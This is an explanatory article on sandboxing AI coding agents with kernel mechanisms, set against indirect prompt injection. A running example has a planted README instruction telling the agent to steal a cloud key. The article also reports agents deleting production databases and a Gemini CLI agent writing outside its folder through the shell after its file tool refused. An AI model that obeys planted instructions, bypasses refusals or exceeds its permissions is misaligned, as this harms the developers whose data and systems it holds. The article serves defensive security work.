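# Confining AI coding agents with kernel sandboxes and policy languages, and what prompt injection can still do

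## How a coding agent acts on a computer, and what prompt injection changes

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code until a programming task is finished. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google are widely used examples. Such agents work on a developer's machine, in a container, or in the automated pipelines that build and test software. Unless somebody restricts an agent, it has all the permissions of the person who started it, so it can read, delete or upload anything that person can.

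Repositories, bug reports and package documentation written by strangers may contain instructions that the developer never saw, and the agent's model may follow them. Confinement limits what the agent can do to the machine and the outside world, whatever it has read. Most proposals for confinement borrow from operating-system security, and they differ mainly in where they place the check between the model's output and a real effect.

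### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this path for Codex CLI, and other coding agents follow much the same pattern. The model only turns text into text. Everything else is the job of the harness, the ordinary program around the model. One pass through the loop has five steps:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of available tools, the user's request and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model.
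2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder".
3. The harness carries out the tool call. For a shell command, it starts a new process on the machine.
4. The process does its work through system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to an address.
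5. The harness collects the output, appends it to the prompt and queries the model again.

The loop ends when the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before then. In Bolin's worked example, a user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to the project's README, the introductory document in most software projects. The model first calls a tool to read the README, and the harness adds the contents to the prompt that the model uses to choose its next action. Every file, web page and error message that the agent reads enters the prompt in the same way.

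A single tool call can lead to many system calls. For example, "run the test suite" is one tool call, but it starts a test runner that loads the project's packages and executes their code. Any of that code may make system calls to open files, launch other programs or contact other machines. The tool call and the system call are the two main places where a rule can apply.

When an agent calls a tool, the harness has the user's task, the tool's name and its arguments, so a rule can refer to things a person would recognise. The harness cannot observe what the command does once it runs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing limits in the operating system because the application can neither observe nor stop what a subprocess does once it has control, and attackers use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. In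 *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) built a test case for this gap, in which an attacker supplies a tool that promises to check whether a code change is well formed. The tool does the check but also deletes a system file that holds group passwords. Both the tool call and its output look harmless, so a monitor that reads only the call and the output cannot detect the deletion.

The deletion is visible at the system call, because the kernel handles the request whichever program made it and however many programs stood in between. But a system call doesn't show why it was made. Opening a configuration file looks the same whether a test needs the file or an attacker does, so Joos and Pradel also give their system-call monitor the user's task, the current tool call and the model's stated reason.

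Some of an agent's actions take effect outside the local kernel's control. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for finding and calling tools. If such a tool runs on another company's server, the developer's kernel handles at most a network message, and any records the tool changes are on that server. A sandbox may not cover every local tool either. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, meaning its enforced limits on what a process and its children can access, applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers have to supply their own guardrails.

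### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta et al., 2025) distinguishes two forms by who the attacker is. In direct injection the attacker types the request, while in indirect injection the attacker controls outside content that the agent processes for an innocent user. The indirect form is the main threat to coding agents. NVIDIA lists its usual carriers as malicious repositories and pull requests, version history, project files that hold standing instructions for agents, and replies from MCP tools.

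Prompt injection works because language models don't separate instructions from data. Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that training a model to prefer real instructions, or marking some of the text as data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The agency therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with real authority that an outsider can trick into misusing it. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the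 way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models. Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents working in software repositories. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no hint of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

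Unlike most real attackers, the contestants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on what a single-turn attack achieves, and they don't estimate how often attacks succeed in practice. They also found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. At a 0.5% success rate, two hundred attempts would yield about one success on average, and an attacker can plant text in public packages with little effort.

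Newer models resist prompt injection better. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, an article in The Decoder, reports figures from Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. That is real progress, but 2% is a lot when a company can lose its cloud account to one successful attack. Attackers also keep adapting. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists repeat rounds of the Gray Swan competition up to August 2026 and a public bounty for attacks on agents in the harnesses that customers use.

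### Why the model cannot guard itself

A developer can tell the model to stay inside the project folder, but the attacker's instructions arrive in the same prompt. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ring-0 by Default* that the system's instructions, the user's request, tool output and file contents all reach one model, and that whatever it outputs runs with the user's full authority. Bolin explains that Codex labels parts of the prompt with roles of different priority. The labels indicate how much weight the model should give each part, but whether it follows them still depends on the model.

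Commey (2026) argues in *Names Are Not Objects* that better training makes an attacker less likely to steer the model but does not rule it out, so the system around the model should be able to contain an agent that an attacker already controls. Commey's threat model assumes the attacker controls the model, the harness and all the code the agent writes.

An agent can do the same damage with no attacker present. Joos and Pradel cite reports of agents that deleted production databases or tried to wipe a user's whole system, and they treat hallucination, misaligned behaviour and manipulation as one containment problem. Chhabra and colleagues add two innocent causes, vague requests and gradual drift in very long conversations. A small experiment by Li and colleagues gives an example of unauthorised initiative in Gemini CLI, whose file tool refuses to write outside the project folder. In five runs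 with a real model and no prompt injection, the agent used the shell to write the file outside the folder every time, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

A kernel that blocks the deletion of a database does so whether the agent is confused or hijacked. But a hijacked agent is harder to confine, because the attacker looks for an action that the rules don't cover.

The developer can instead check the agent by approving each action by hand. NVIDIA calls this the most common safeguard, but warns that people who face a stream of approval requests start to approve them without reading. Most of the checking therefore has to happen outside the model and work without human supervision.

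### The reference monitor

The standard test for such a checkpoint comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson was concerned about a malicious user with legitimate access who could run programs of his own choosing. An injected coding agent, one that is following planted instructions, is in almost exactly that position.

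Anderson's study proposed building on the idea of a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what is allowed. The list amounts to a table in which each row is a subject (a user or a program), each column is an object (such as a file), and each cell holds the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that makes this comparison.

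The checkpoint must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter it can bypass it. It must always be invoked, which later authors call complete mediation. And it must be small enough to allow "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured", because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case. Anderson counts any program that skips the check as part of the security mechanism, so that program must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyze and test completely.

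Anderson showed how a real system fails. On a Honeywell computer of the period, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with that memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The system was also open to tampering, since testers had already broken in several times.

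The requirements apply to any mechanism, so they can be used to judge every proposal to confine coding agents. Li and colleagues find that rules written in the prompt meet none of the three, because the model may ignore them, injected text can override them, and nobody can verify in advance how a neural network will respond. They find that sandboxes on the host machine meet all three. That seems generous on the last requirement, because they ask whether someone can check the policy beforehand. But Anderson wanted assurance about the mechanism itself, and a modern general-purpose kernel is far larger than the supervisor he rejected.

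Commey states complete mediation as a property of the whole agent, which can affect files, programs or the network only through the checkpoint. This is harder to achieve than to claim. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway for tool calls built into a kernel, and its author first reported that the system mediated all 123 paths. A rebuilt test found 59 paths and counted 43 of them as mediated, and the author withdrew the earlier claim except for two of the system's interfaces.

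Anderson also noted that the concept assumes the system has identified its users correctly, the hardware works, and somebody protects the premises and the communication lines. Identification is a particular problem for agents, because the system correctly identifies an injected agent as the developer's own program. A monitor can establish that this program may read a certain file, but not whether the developer wanted the file read or the agent was following instructions in a stranger's README.

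### A running example

One small example is enough to compare the mechanisms. A developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in the folder /work/app. The agent may write in that folder and connect to two outside services, a package registry, where it gets the project's libraries, and a git host, where the team stores its code. The developer's home directory contains a key to the company's cloud account, which the agent doesn't need for this task. The README of one of the project's libraries contains a planted instruction to read the key and send it to an attacker.

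The attack can begin during ordinary work. The agent runs the test, sees an error from the dependency, and opens the README to learn how to use the library. Reading the README puts the planted instruction in the prompt. If the model follows it, the harness receives a tool call and a process starts. That process calls the kernel to open the key file and later to send data over the network. A rule could stop the attack at the tool call, at the opening of the file, or at the network connection.

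The permitted actions make this case difficult. Running the test executes the dependency's code, whatever its README contains. The agent must be able to change files in /work/app, which other programs may run later. It also needs access to the git host, which accepts uploads from both the developer and the attacker.

There are five competing views on how to confine this agent. The first is that the developer should set fixed kernel rules before the agent starts, using containers together with two Linux mechanisms, seccomp, which restricts system calls, and Landlock, which restricts file access. The second is that a supervisor should pause doubtful system calls while the agent runs and judge them in light of the task. The third is that each tool call should be checked against rules written in Cedar, an open-source language for stating who may do what to which resource. People who hold the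 fourth view argue that no single action reveals enough, so the rules must track what the agent has already read and where that data goes. People who hold the fifth distrust a kernel shared with the agent and want to give it a separate kernel or separate hardware.

They differ on whether every effect the agent causes passes through the checkpoint, how much harm an injected agent can do without breaking a rule, and whether anyone can write rules accurate enough to protect the key and still let the agent fix the test.

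## The case for fixed kernel rules: containers, seccomp and Landlock

An injected model can produce any text, but the harness has to start a process to act on it. That process can do almost nothing except compute in its own memory. To read a cloud key, delete a folder or contact another machine, it must make a system call, and the kernel decides whether the call succeeds. The kernel checks the process and its request against rules that the developer set before the agent started. The prompt isn't part of that check, so nothing an attacker writes in a README can change the result.

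This also means the protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists prompt injection. A rule that blocks access to the key file would still protect it if every injection succeeded.

Hampiholi (2025), in *Sandboxing agents at the kernel level*, assumes that an agent can send out anything its process can read, so he wants the kernel to block access to secret files. He draws on his work at Greptile, whose code review agent explores repositories through a terminal. In his example, a user asks the agent to look for bugs and also to write a haiku using all the characters in a secret file. Greptile filters user input and model output, and the model may refuse the request anyway. But a secret can be disguised in countless ways, and Hampiholi expects a clever enough attacker to get past all of these checks.

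The limits also pass from each process to the processes it starts. If the test command launches a test runner, and a package in the project then launches another program, that program runs under the same limits as the original command, even though nobody knew it would run. Since the rules don't change during the session, a person can read them beforehand and work out what they allow.

### What a container provides and what it shares

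Linux has no single container feature. A program such as Docker or Podman builds a container out of several kernel features, roughly in this order:

1. It starts a process in new namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes their own version of something that the whole system normally shares, such as the list of mounted file systems, the list of running processes or the network connections. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside until somebody sets one up.
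2. It arranges the files. It mounts the folders that the process should have, then changes the process's root directory so that every path starts there.
3. It puts the process in a control group, which caps memory, processor time and the number of processes. A runaway build then can't take the whole machine down, though the cap does nothing for secrets.
4. It drops capabilities. Linux divides the powers of the root (administrator) account into about forty capabilities, such as the power to load code into the kernel. A process without a capability can't use that power even if it runs as root.
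5. It installs a seccomp filter and starts the requested program.

A container protects the cloud key mainly through the arrangement of its files. Hampiholi shows why by tracing a file-open request through the kernel's source code. The kernel resolves a path one folder at a time, beginning at the process's own root directory. At each folder it checks whether the process may pass through and whether another file system is mounted on top. At the end it checks whether the process may open the file. A file can therefore be hidden at the starting point, along the route or at the final permission check. Containers use the first two. If the developer's home directory isn't part of the container, the kernel can't resolve the path to the key, and the process gets the same error as for a file that never existed. Greptile runs its agent in a Podman container without root privileges for this reason.

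All containers on a machine share the host's kernel. The agent's commands make system calls to the same kernel code as the developer's email program, so a flaw in that code endangers both, which is why some people want a separate kernel. A container also shares whatever the developer mounts into it. In the running example, /work/app inside the container is the real project folder. Sharing the socket, or communication endpoint, through which Docker receives commands is much worse. Anthropic's sandboxing documentation for Claude Code warns that access to this socket amounts to access to the host.

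Namespaces also have a weakness as a security tool, because they were designed for other purposes. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* says that they lack fine-grained restrictions and that their complexity can cause security problems. An ordinary process can create a user namespace without any capability, and it then holds every capability inside that namespace. These capabilities apply only to things the new namespace owns, but they still let the process reach parts of the kernel that unprivileged programs otherwise couldn't.

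Ubuntu has restricted user namespaces since version 24.04. This blocks bubblewrap, a sandboxing tool that Codex and Claude Code both use on Linux, because it needs user namespaces to work without root. Anthropic's documentation describes an exemption for bubblewrap alone, while OpenAI's *Sandbox* page for Codex suggests turning the restriction off for the whole machine. Anthropic's fix is better because installing a sandbox shouldn't require removing a protection from every other program.

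### How a seccomp filter decides

The original seccomp, from 2005, had a single setting. A process that turned it on could only read, write, exit and return from a signal, and the kernel killed the process if it made any other system call. Linux 3.5 added the present form in 2012, which lets a program supply its own filter. Rahalkar's *Seccomp-BPF* explains how the filter runs.

When a process makes a system call, the processor switches into the kernel. Before the kernel looks up the code for that call, it runs the seccomp filter on a small record containing the call's number, the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and six raw arguments. The filter, a short program in a deliberately limited language, compares these values with constants and returns a verdict. Depending on the verdict, the kernel may carry out the call, return an error, log the call,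 kill the process or pass the decision to a supervising program. If a process has several filters, the kernel applies the strictest verdict.

The filter needs the architecture because the meaning of a call's number depends on it. On a PC, a 32-bit program can open a file with call number 5, but a 64-bit program uses 257. A 64-bit Linux system can run both kinds, so a filter that checks only the number can apply its rules to the wrong call.

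More seriously, the filter can't read file names passed as arguments. To open the README, a process stores the file's name in its memory and passes the kernel the memory address. The filter receives that address but can't look up what is there, so it can't distinguish opening the README from opening the cloud key. Rahalkar describes this boundary as deliberate, since a filter that could read a process's memory would itself be a vulnerability. The filter can't check network destinations either, because a process also passes those by memory address.

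A seccomp filter can check arguments that are plain numbers. Rahalkar gives the example of a program that may write only to standard output and standard error, which are numbered 1 and 2. But in practice seccomp is most useful for blocking a whole kind of action, such as mounting file systems or inspecting other processes. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex used seccomp this way on Linux to block network access, and left the file rules to Landlock.

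### How Landlock judges files

Landlock can restrict access to specific files because it checks access inside the kernel, after the kernel has resolved the path to a file. Any process can use it without root privileges, so a coding agent's harness can confine the commands it runs on a machine the developer doesn't administer.

*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes how a process confines itself in three steps. The process first creates a rule set and lists the kinds of action the set will govern, such as reading files, writing files and making TCP connections. It then adds rules that allow some of those actions, and finally applies the set to itself. From then on, the kernel refuses every governed action that no rule allows. The set places no new limits on actions missing from the list.

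A Landlock file rule names a folder and the actions the process may perform on anything beneath it. Rules can only allow access, so a developer who allows reading in the whole home directory can't add an exception for the cloud key and has to list the folders the agent needs instead. Salaün recommends granting access as far down the directory tree as possible.

Under Landlock, a child process starts with its parent's limits. It can add layers of rules, up to 16 in total, and an access must satisfy every layer as well as the system's ordinary permissions. No system call removes a layer. If one did, an injected agent could run a program that called it. Landlock also stops a confined process from using the kernel's debugging interface on a process outside its limits, since it could otherwise act through that process.

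Landlock leaves some gaps. The kernel checks read and write permission when a process opens a file, so a file already open when the limits took effect remains usable. The harness should close anything sensitive before it starts a command. Linux man-pages' *landlock(7)* also lists actions that Landlock can't yet restrict, including looking up a file's details and changing its owner or permission bits. A process that can't open the cloud key may therefore still be able to confirm that it exists. A container that leaves out the home directory prevents this, which is a good reason to use Landlock and a container together.

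The network rules are much cruder than the file rules. They cover port numbers, which identify a kind of service, but not host names. A program has usually translated the host's name into a numeric address before it connects to a server, so the kernel receives only the address and the port. A rule that allows TCP port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, lets the agent reach the attacker's server as well as the package registry and the git host.

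Landlock has gained features gradually, so the same program can have different protections on different machines. The kernel releases below come from the Linux man-pages. Entries without a release come from the kernel documentation, which gives only Landlock's version number.

| Landlock version | Linux release | What a rule set can newly control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, running, creating and deleting files in a folder tree |
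| 2 | 5.19 | Moving or linking files between folders (version 1 always refused this) |
| 3 | 6.2 | Cutting a file short |
| 4 | 6.7 | TCP connections and listening, by port |
| 5 | 6.10 | Control commands to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals and "abstract" Unix sockets (local connections without a file) that reach outside the sandbox |
| 7 | 6.15 | Logging of refusals |
| 8 | 7.0 | Applying the limits to all threads of a process at once |
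| 9 | not given | Unix sockets that have a file path |
| 10 | not given | UDP traffic, by port |
| 11 | not given | Giving up new privileges in the same step as applying the rules |
| 12 | not given | Use of capabilities and namespaces |

Two of the late additions matter a lot for agents. Since version 9, Landlock can stop a process from connecting to a socket that has a file path, such as Docker's control socket. Version 10 added restrictions on UDP, which earlier rule sets left open even if they blocked every TCP port.

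Salaün advises programs to check which version of Landlock the kernel supports and drop the rules that version doesn't support. His sample code runs unconfined if the kernel lacks Landlock. This approach is sensible for a document viewer that uses Landlock as an extra precaution, but it's a poor default for a coding agent, because the developer may believe a limit is in force when the program has silently dropped it.

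### The running example as rules

A small rule set for the agent that has to fix the failing test could look like this, in plain words and without details such as name lookups:

```
Files (Landlock)
  read and run           /usr, /lib, /etc
  read, write and run    /work/app, /tmp/agent

Network (Landlock)
  connect over TCP       port 443

System calls (seccomp)
  refuse                 mounting, debugging other processes,
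                         loading code into the kernel
  allow                  everything else
```

Landlock refuses any file access or TCP connection that isn't on its allowlist. The home directory isn't on the list, so blocking access to a key stored there needs no rule of its own.

Suppose the agent edits the failing test, and a process tries to open a file in /work/app for writing. The seccomp filter allows the system call based on its number. A Landlock rule allows writing in /work/app, and the ordinary file permissions allow it too, so the file opens.

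Next the model follows the planted instruction, and a process tries to open the cloud key. This uses the same system call as before, so the filter allows it. But no Landlock rule covers the key or any folder above it, so the process gets a permission error.

A process then tries to debug the harness, whose memory might hold other secrets. The filter matches the debugging call's number and returns an error before the kernel runs any of that call's code.

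Finally, a process connects to the attacker's server on port 443. The filter allows connections and Landlock allows the port, so the connection succeeds. The attacker doesn't get the key, but the process can send any file it can read, including the company's source code in /work/app. To limit the agent to the package registry and the git host, the developer needs a component that filters connections by host name. Developers usually cut off the direct network connection and route all traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on only approved connections.

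### Allowlist or blocklist

The example uses an allowlist for files and a blocklist for system calls. Security engineers usually prefer allowlists, because a forgotten entry then causes an error rather than a security hole. Rahalkar shows an allowlist of 56 system calls for a simple file server. None of them starts a new program, so an intruder who takes over the server can't open a command shell. Google's Chrome browser confines the processes that display web pages even more tightly, so they can't open files or network connections.

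Both programs have a narrow job that their developers know in advance, but a coding agent runs whatever compiler, language runtime or package script the project needs. According to the comments in docs.rs' *ai-jail 0.9.0*, ai-jail, an open-source sandbox for coding agents, uses a blocklist because these tools have unpredictable needs and blocking only known dangers best balances security and compatibility. Its filter blocks 43 system calls on an ordinary PC and 48 in its strictest mode. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of more than 300, by Rahalkar's count.

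Ideally, ai-jail would stop programs from using clone3 to create new namespaces. But the standard C library on Linux uses the same call to start threads, so blocking it would break multi-threaded programs. The filter can't block only the first use, because clone3 takes its options through a memory address and seccomp filters can't read the memory there. ai-jail therefore allows the call and relies on bubblewrap to contain the consequences.

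A blocklist doesn't protect against calls that its author didn't think of or that didn't exist when it was written. For example, Linux 5.2 introduced a new set of calls for mounting file systems, and ai-jail has to block seven of them in addition to the old one. A blocklist that named only the old call would have let the new ones through until somebody updated it. ai-jail also blocks io_uring, a newer interface that lets a program queue operations for the kernel, because a seccomp filter checks system calls and the queued operations don't arrive as separate system calls.

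Developers can build an allowlist by recording the system calls that a program makes during typical work, but an agent's next task may need a different compiler, and the list would then fail. The list would also have to include the calls that open files, connect to servers and start programs, which are the calls an injected agent needs to steal data. An allowlist would mainly help by shrinking the amount of kernel code that an attacker can probe for flaws, and that wouldn't have changed what happened to the key in the example. For coding agents, a blocklist for system calls with an allowlist for files seems the right combination, if someone keeps the blocklist current.

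### The sandboxes built into Codex and Claude Code

Codex and Claude Code both come with a sandbox that uses operating system mechanisms. On macOS, they use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing framework. The harness gives Seatbelt a profile of what a command may do, and the kernel enforces it on the command and its child processes. macOS has no namespaces, so the command works with the real file system, and the kernel blocks any access the profile forbids.

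On Linux the details have changed quickly. Willison found Landlock and seccomp in Codex in November 2025. OpenAI's documentation now tells Linux users to install bubblewrap, and Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, lists bubblewrap together with Landlock. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets. The two products have these defaults:

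| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox active from the start | Yes | No, the user must turn it on |
| Commands can write to | The project folder and folders the user adds | The working folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds |
| Commands can read | Everything | Everything except what the user blocks |
| Network | Off | Only approved hosts, and the list starts empty |
| When a command needs more | Codex asks the user | Claude Code asks about new hosts, and the model may request a run outside the sandbox |

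The Codex column describes its ordinary working mode. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) also lists a mode that forbids all writing, one with no limits, and one for automated pipelines, in which Codex enforces nothing because it is expected to run inside a container that already does.

The rows on reading matter most for the running example. With either product's default settings, a sandboxed command can open the cloud key. Anthropic states that the default allows reading credential files and that Claude Code has no built-in list of files to protect. The network rule stops the theft, but only until the developer approves a host where the attacker can also receive data. Both products let users block chosen files, and a developer with a cloud key on the machine should do so before the first session.

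Claude Code can also let a command use a credential without receiving its real value. On Linux, a command that reads a masked file gets a placeholder instead of the secret. The proxy outside the sandbox inserts the secret when a request goes to a host that the user has approved for it. This requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic.

The same proxy can filter traffic by host name, which Landlock can't do. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a network namespace with no outside connection, so traffic can leave only through the proxy. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. The proxy checks the requested host name against the approved list and by default doesn't look inside encrypted traffic. Anthropic argues that file and network limits depend on each other, because without network limits an injected agent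 could send out any key it can read, and without file limits it could alter the system to regain network access.

Claude Code blocks writes to certain files even inside the project folder, because other programs may later use them outside the sandbox. These files include its own settings, shell startup files and git hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file and web tools and local MCP servers run outside it under separate permission rules, so blocking commands from accessing a file doesn't necessarily block the agent. Anthropic recommends that users who want one boundary around everything run the whole Claude Code process inside a container or its standalone sandbox program.

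Both companies present the sandbox as a way to ask the user fewer questions. OpenAI says, without giving measurements, that it reduces approval fatigue, the problem NVIDIA warns about. Claude Code has a mode that automatically approves most sandboxed commands but still asks about new hosts and deletions in critical locations. Fewer prompts could improve security as well as comfort if people read the remaining ones more carefully.

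The gain depends on the sandbox running. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, though an administrator can make it refuse to start. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request to rerun it outside, and a prompt injection can trigger the same request. The user normally has to approve the rerun, but if the user has already set a rule allowing the command, that rule also applies outside the sandbox and no approval prompt appears. Anthropic offers a strict setting that disables reruns outside the sandbox, and anyone who relies on the sandbox for protection should use it.

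Many developers will leave the option on because ordinary tools break without it. Docker commands don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic suggests listing them as exceptions, which then run with the user's full access. When a command needs a new host, the proxy can hold the connection while the user decides, but when a write breaks the file rules, the kernel refuses it at once and the command fails. The developer can then loosen the rules for every later command or run this one without any.

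## The case for supervising system calls as they run

Fixed rules must be written before anyone knows what the agent will do. In the running example, the agent may install a missing library, which needs the network, and then run the test, which doesn't. Fixed rules have to allow the network for both steps, so the library's code can still contact other machines while the test runs. A supervisor, a separate program that makes decisions while the agent works, could allow connections during the installation and block them once the test runner starts.

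*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) is designed for agents that generate their commands as they go. The safe limit then often depends on facts that exist only at run time, such as the numeric address behind a host name or the arguments passed to a program. The harness also has information that nobody could have put in a rule file beforehand, such as which tool the model just called and what the previous step did. From this, it may be clear that the current part of the task shouldn't start any new programs.

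The mechanisms from the previous section can't use such facts. A process can tighten its own Landlock limits, but no outside program can do it for the process, and an injected process can't be relied on to do so. Seccomp filters keep no state between calls. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes how this affects ordinary containers. The program that sets up a container often has to install the seccomp filter before it starts the requested program, so the filter must allow the call that starts programs. The filter then has to keep allowing that call for as long as the container runs, even if nothing inside needs it again.

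### Four ways to watch a system call

Linux offers four main ways to watch what a process asks of the kernel.

| Mechanism | When it sees the call | Can it refuse? | Who can normally use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ptrace | Before the kernel carries it out | Yes | The developer |
| Seccomp user notification | Before the kernel carries it out | Yes | The developer |
| eBPF tracing | As it happens | No, it only records | An administrator |
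| eBPF on security hooks | Partway through, before the access takes place | Yes | An administrator |

ptrace is the interface that debuggers use. The kernel stops the process at a system call and wakes the tracing program, which can read the process's memory and cancel the call. Early sandboxes worked this way. The computer has to switch to the tracer and back for every call, including harmless ones, and Jia and colleagues say that programs with high performance needs may be unable to afford it.

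User notification, added in Linux 5.0, avoids many of those switches. A seccomp filter handles most calls in the kernel and forwards only selected ones to the supervisor. The process sleeps until the supervisor answers. The supervisor can return an error, do the requested work itself and pass back the result, or tell the kernel to continue with the call.

Forwarding a call to a supervisor is still slow. On Linux 5.15, Jia and colleagues found that a trivial system call took about 244 processor cycles with no filter, about 330 with a filter in the kernel and about 15,000 with a supervisor. They also tested six server programs, including web servers and databases. When every call went to the supervisor, average response time rose by between 48% and 188%. When a kernel filter handled the routine calls, the increase was between 5% and 108%.

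Supervision should be faster on newer kernels. Vagin (2023) proposed running the supervisor on the same processor core as the process waiting for it, and reported that this cut the time for each exchange from 12 microseconds to about 3. Torvalds added the change to Linux 6.6 in *Merge tag 'seccomp-v6.6-rc1'*, but a supervisor has to turn it on.

The other two mechanisms use eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel after the kernel verifies that they are safe to run. A tracing program attaches to an event, such as the opening of a file, and records it. Tracing adds little overhead because the process doesn't wait for a decision, but the harm may be done before anyone reads the record.

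An eBPF program can also attach to the hooks of the Linux Security Modules framework, which are points deep in the kernel where a security module such as Landlock can refuse access to a file or a connection. The kernel makes the decision without switching to another process. Jia and colleagues' own eBPF filter ran in about 60 cycles, but this is a rough guide to the overhead because the filter ran at the start of the system call, not at a security hook. They point out that security modules apply to the whole system, and that a hook can't protect kernel code that runs before the call reaches it. Attaching a program to these hooks also requires administrator rights, which is a bigger obstacle on a developer's laptop.

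Jia and colleagues propose a fifth option, writing seccomp filters in eBPF so that they can keep state between calls. In their test, a filter allowed one set of calls while a server started up and another once it was serving requests. This cut the calls available during startup by 34% to 55% across the six servers. Kernel developers were unconvinced, and a seccomp maintainer wanted an "overwhelmingly good reason" before accepting eBPF there. The idea also fits servers better than agents. A server's programmer can mark when startup ends, but an agent may install a library, run the test, see another error and go back to installing.

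### The race between check and use

A supervisor's great advantage over a seccomp filter is that it can look up the file name or network address that a process has stored in its memory. But the contents of that memory may change after the supervisor checks them. Suppose a process asks to open a file, and the supervisor reads the name, finds that it is the README and tells the kernel to continue. The kernel then reads the name again from the same memory, and by then it may be the name of a different file.

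The supervisor's check is reliable only if the name stays the same. But only the thread that made the call is paused, and another thread of the same program can change the name in memory after the supervisor checks it and before the kernel uses it. The supervisor may approve the README while the kernel opens the cloud key. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* therefore states that user notification "must not be used to make security policy decisions". A supervisor should let a call continue only when another mechanism would block it if its arguments changed. In the running example, Landlock protects the key in this way, whichever name the supervisor approves.

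To remove the race, the supervisor copies the file name into its own memory, checks the copy, uses it to open the file itself, and passes the open file to the waiting process. The original call never runs, so the kernel never rereads the name from the process's memory, and changing it there has no effect.

The supervisor still has to check that the call is waiting. A signal may have interrupted it, or the process may have ended and the kernel may have given its process ID to another process. According to the Linux manual page, the supervisor should check this with the kernel after each read, before using the data.

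Private copies also make the supervisor's mistakes more serious. The supervisor runs outside the sandbox, so the process's Landlock rules don't limit which files the supervisor can open. If one of its checks is faulty, it could give the process a file that those rules would have blocked. The supervisor is therefore part of the code that must be correct for the protection to hold, which Anderson wanted to keep small enough to verify.

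This method doesn't work for one important call, the one that starts a program. That call replaces the program in the process that makes it, so the supervisor can't make it on another process's behalf. Sandlock instead uses ptrace to freeze every thread and process that could write to the memory holding the call's arguments, then reads the arguments and lets the call continue. If it can't freeze them all, it refuses the call.

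Jia and colleagues describe ways to fix this race in the kernel, such as copying the arguments to memory that only the kernel can access or blocking writes to them during the call. They also note that eBPF's existing functions for reading a process's memory don't prevent the race, so a tracing program that relies on them could log one file name while the process opens another file. Security hooks avoid this problem for files because they run after the kernel has turned the name into a particular file.

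### How Sandlock divides the work

Sandlock is an open-source sandbox for Linux that runs without root privileges. Wang and Zheng's rule is to make each decision at the earliest point where it can be made soundly. Anything they can settle before a command starts goes into Landlock or a seccomp filter, and only the rest goes to the supervisor. Sandlock starts a command in four steps:

1. It creates a child process that will run the command.
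2. The child applies Landlock rules for files, TCP ports and local communication between processes.
3. The child installs a seccomp filter that refuses some calls, forwards others to the supervisor and lets the remainder through.
4. The child waits until the supervisor is ready, and only then starts the command.

Sandlock requires Landlock version 6 and does not run on kernels with an older version. Salaün's sample code, by contrast, silently loses protection on older kernels.

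The supervisor blocks connections to the attacker's server, which Landlock's rule for port 443 allowed in the running example. Sandlock looks up the addresses of the package registry and the git host when it starts, and keeps them for the whole run. When a process tries to connect, the supervisor copies the destination, compares it with those addresses, and makes the connection itself only if it finds a match.

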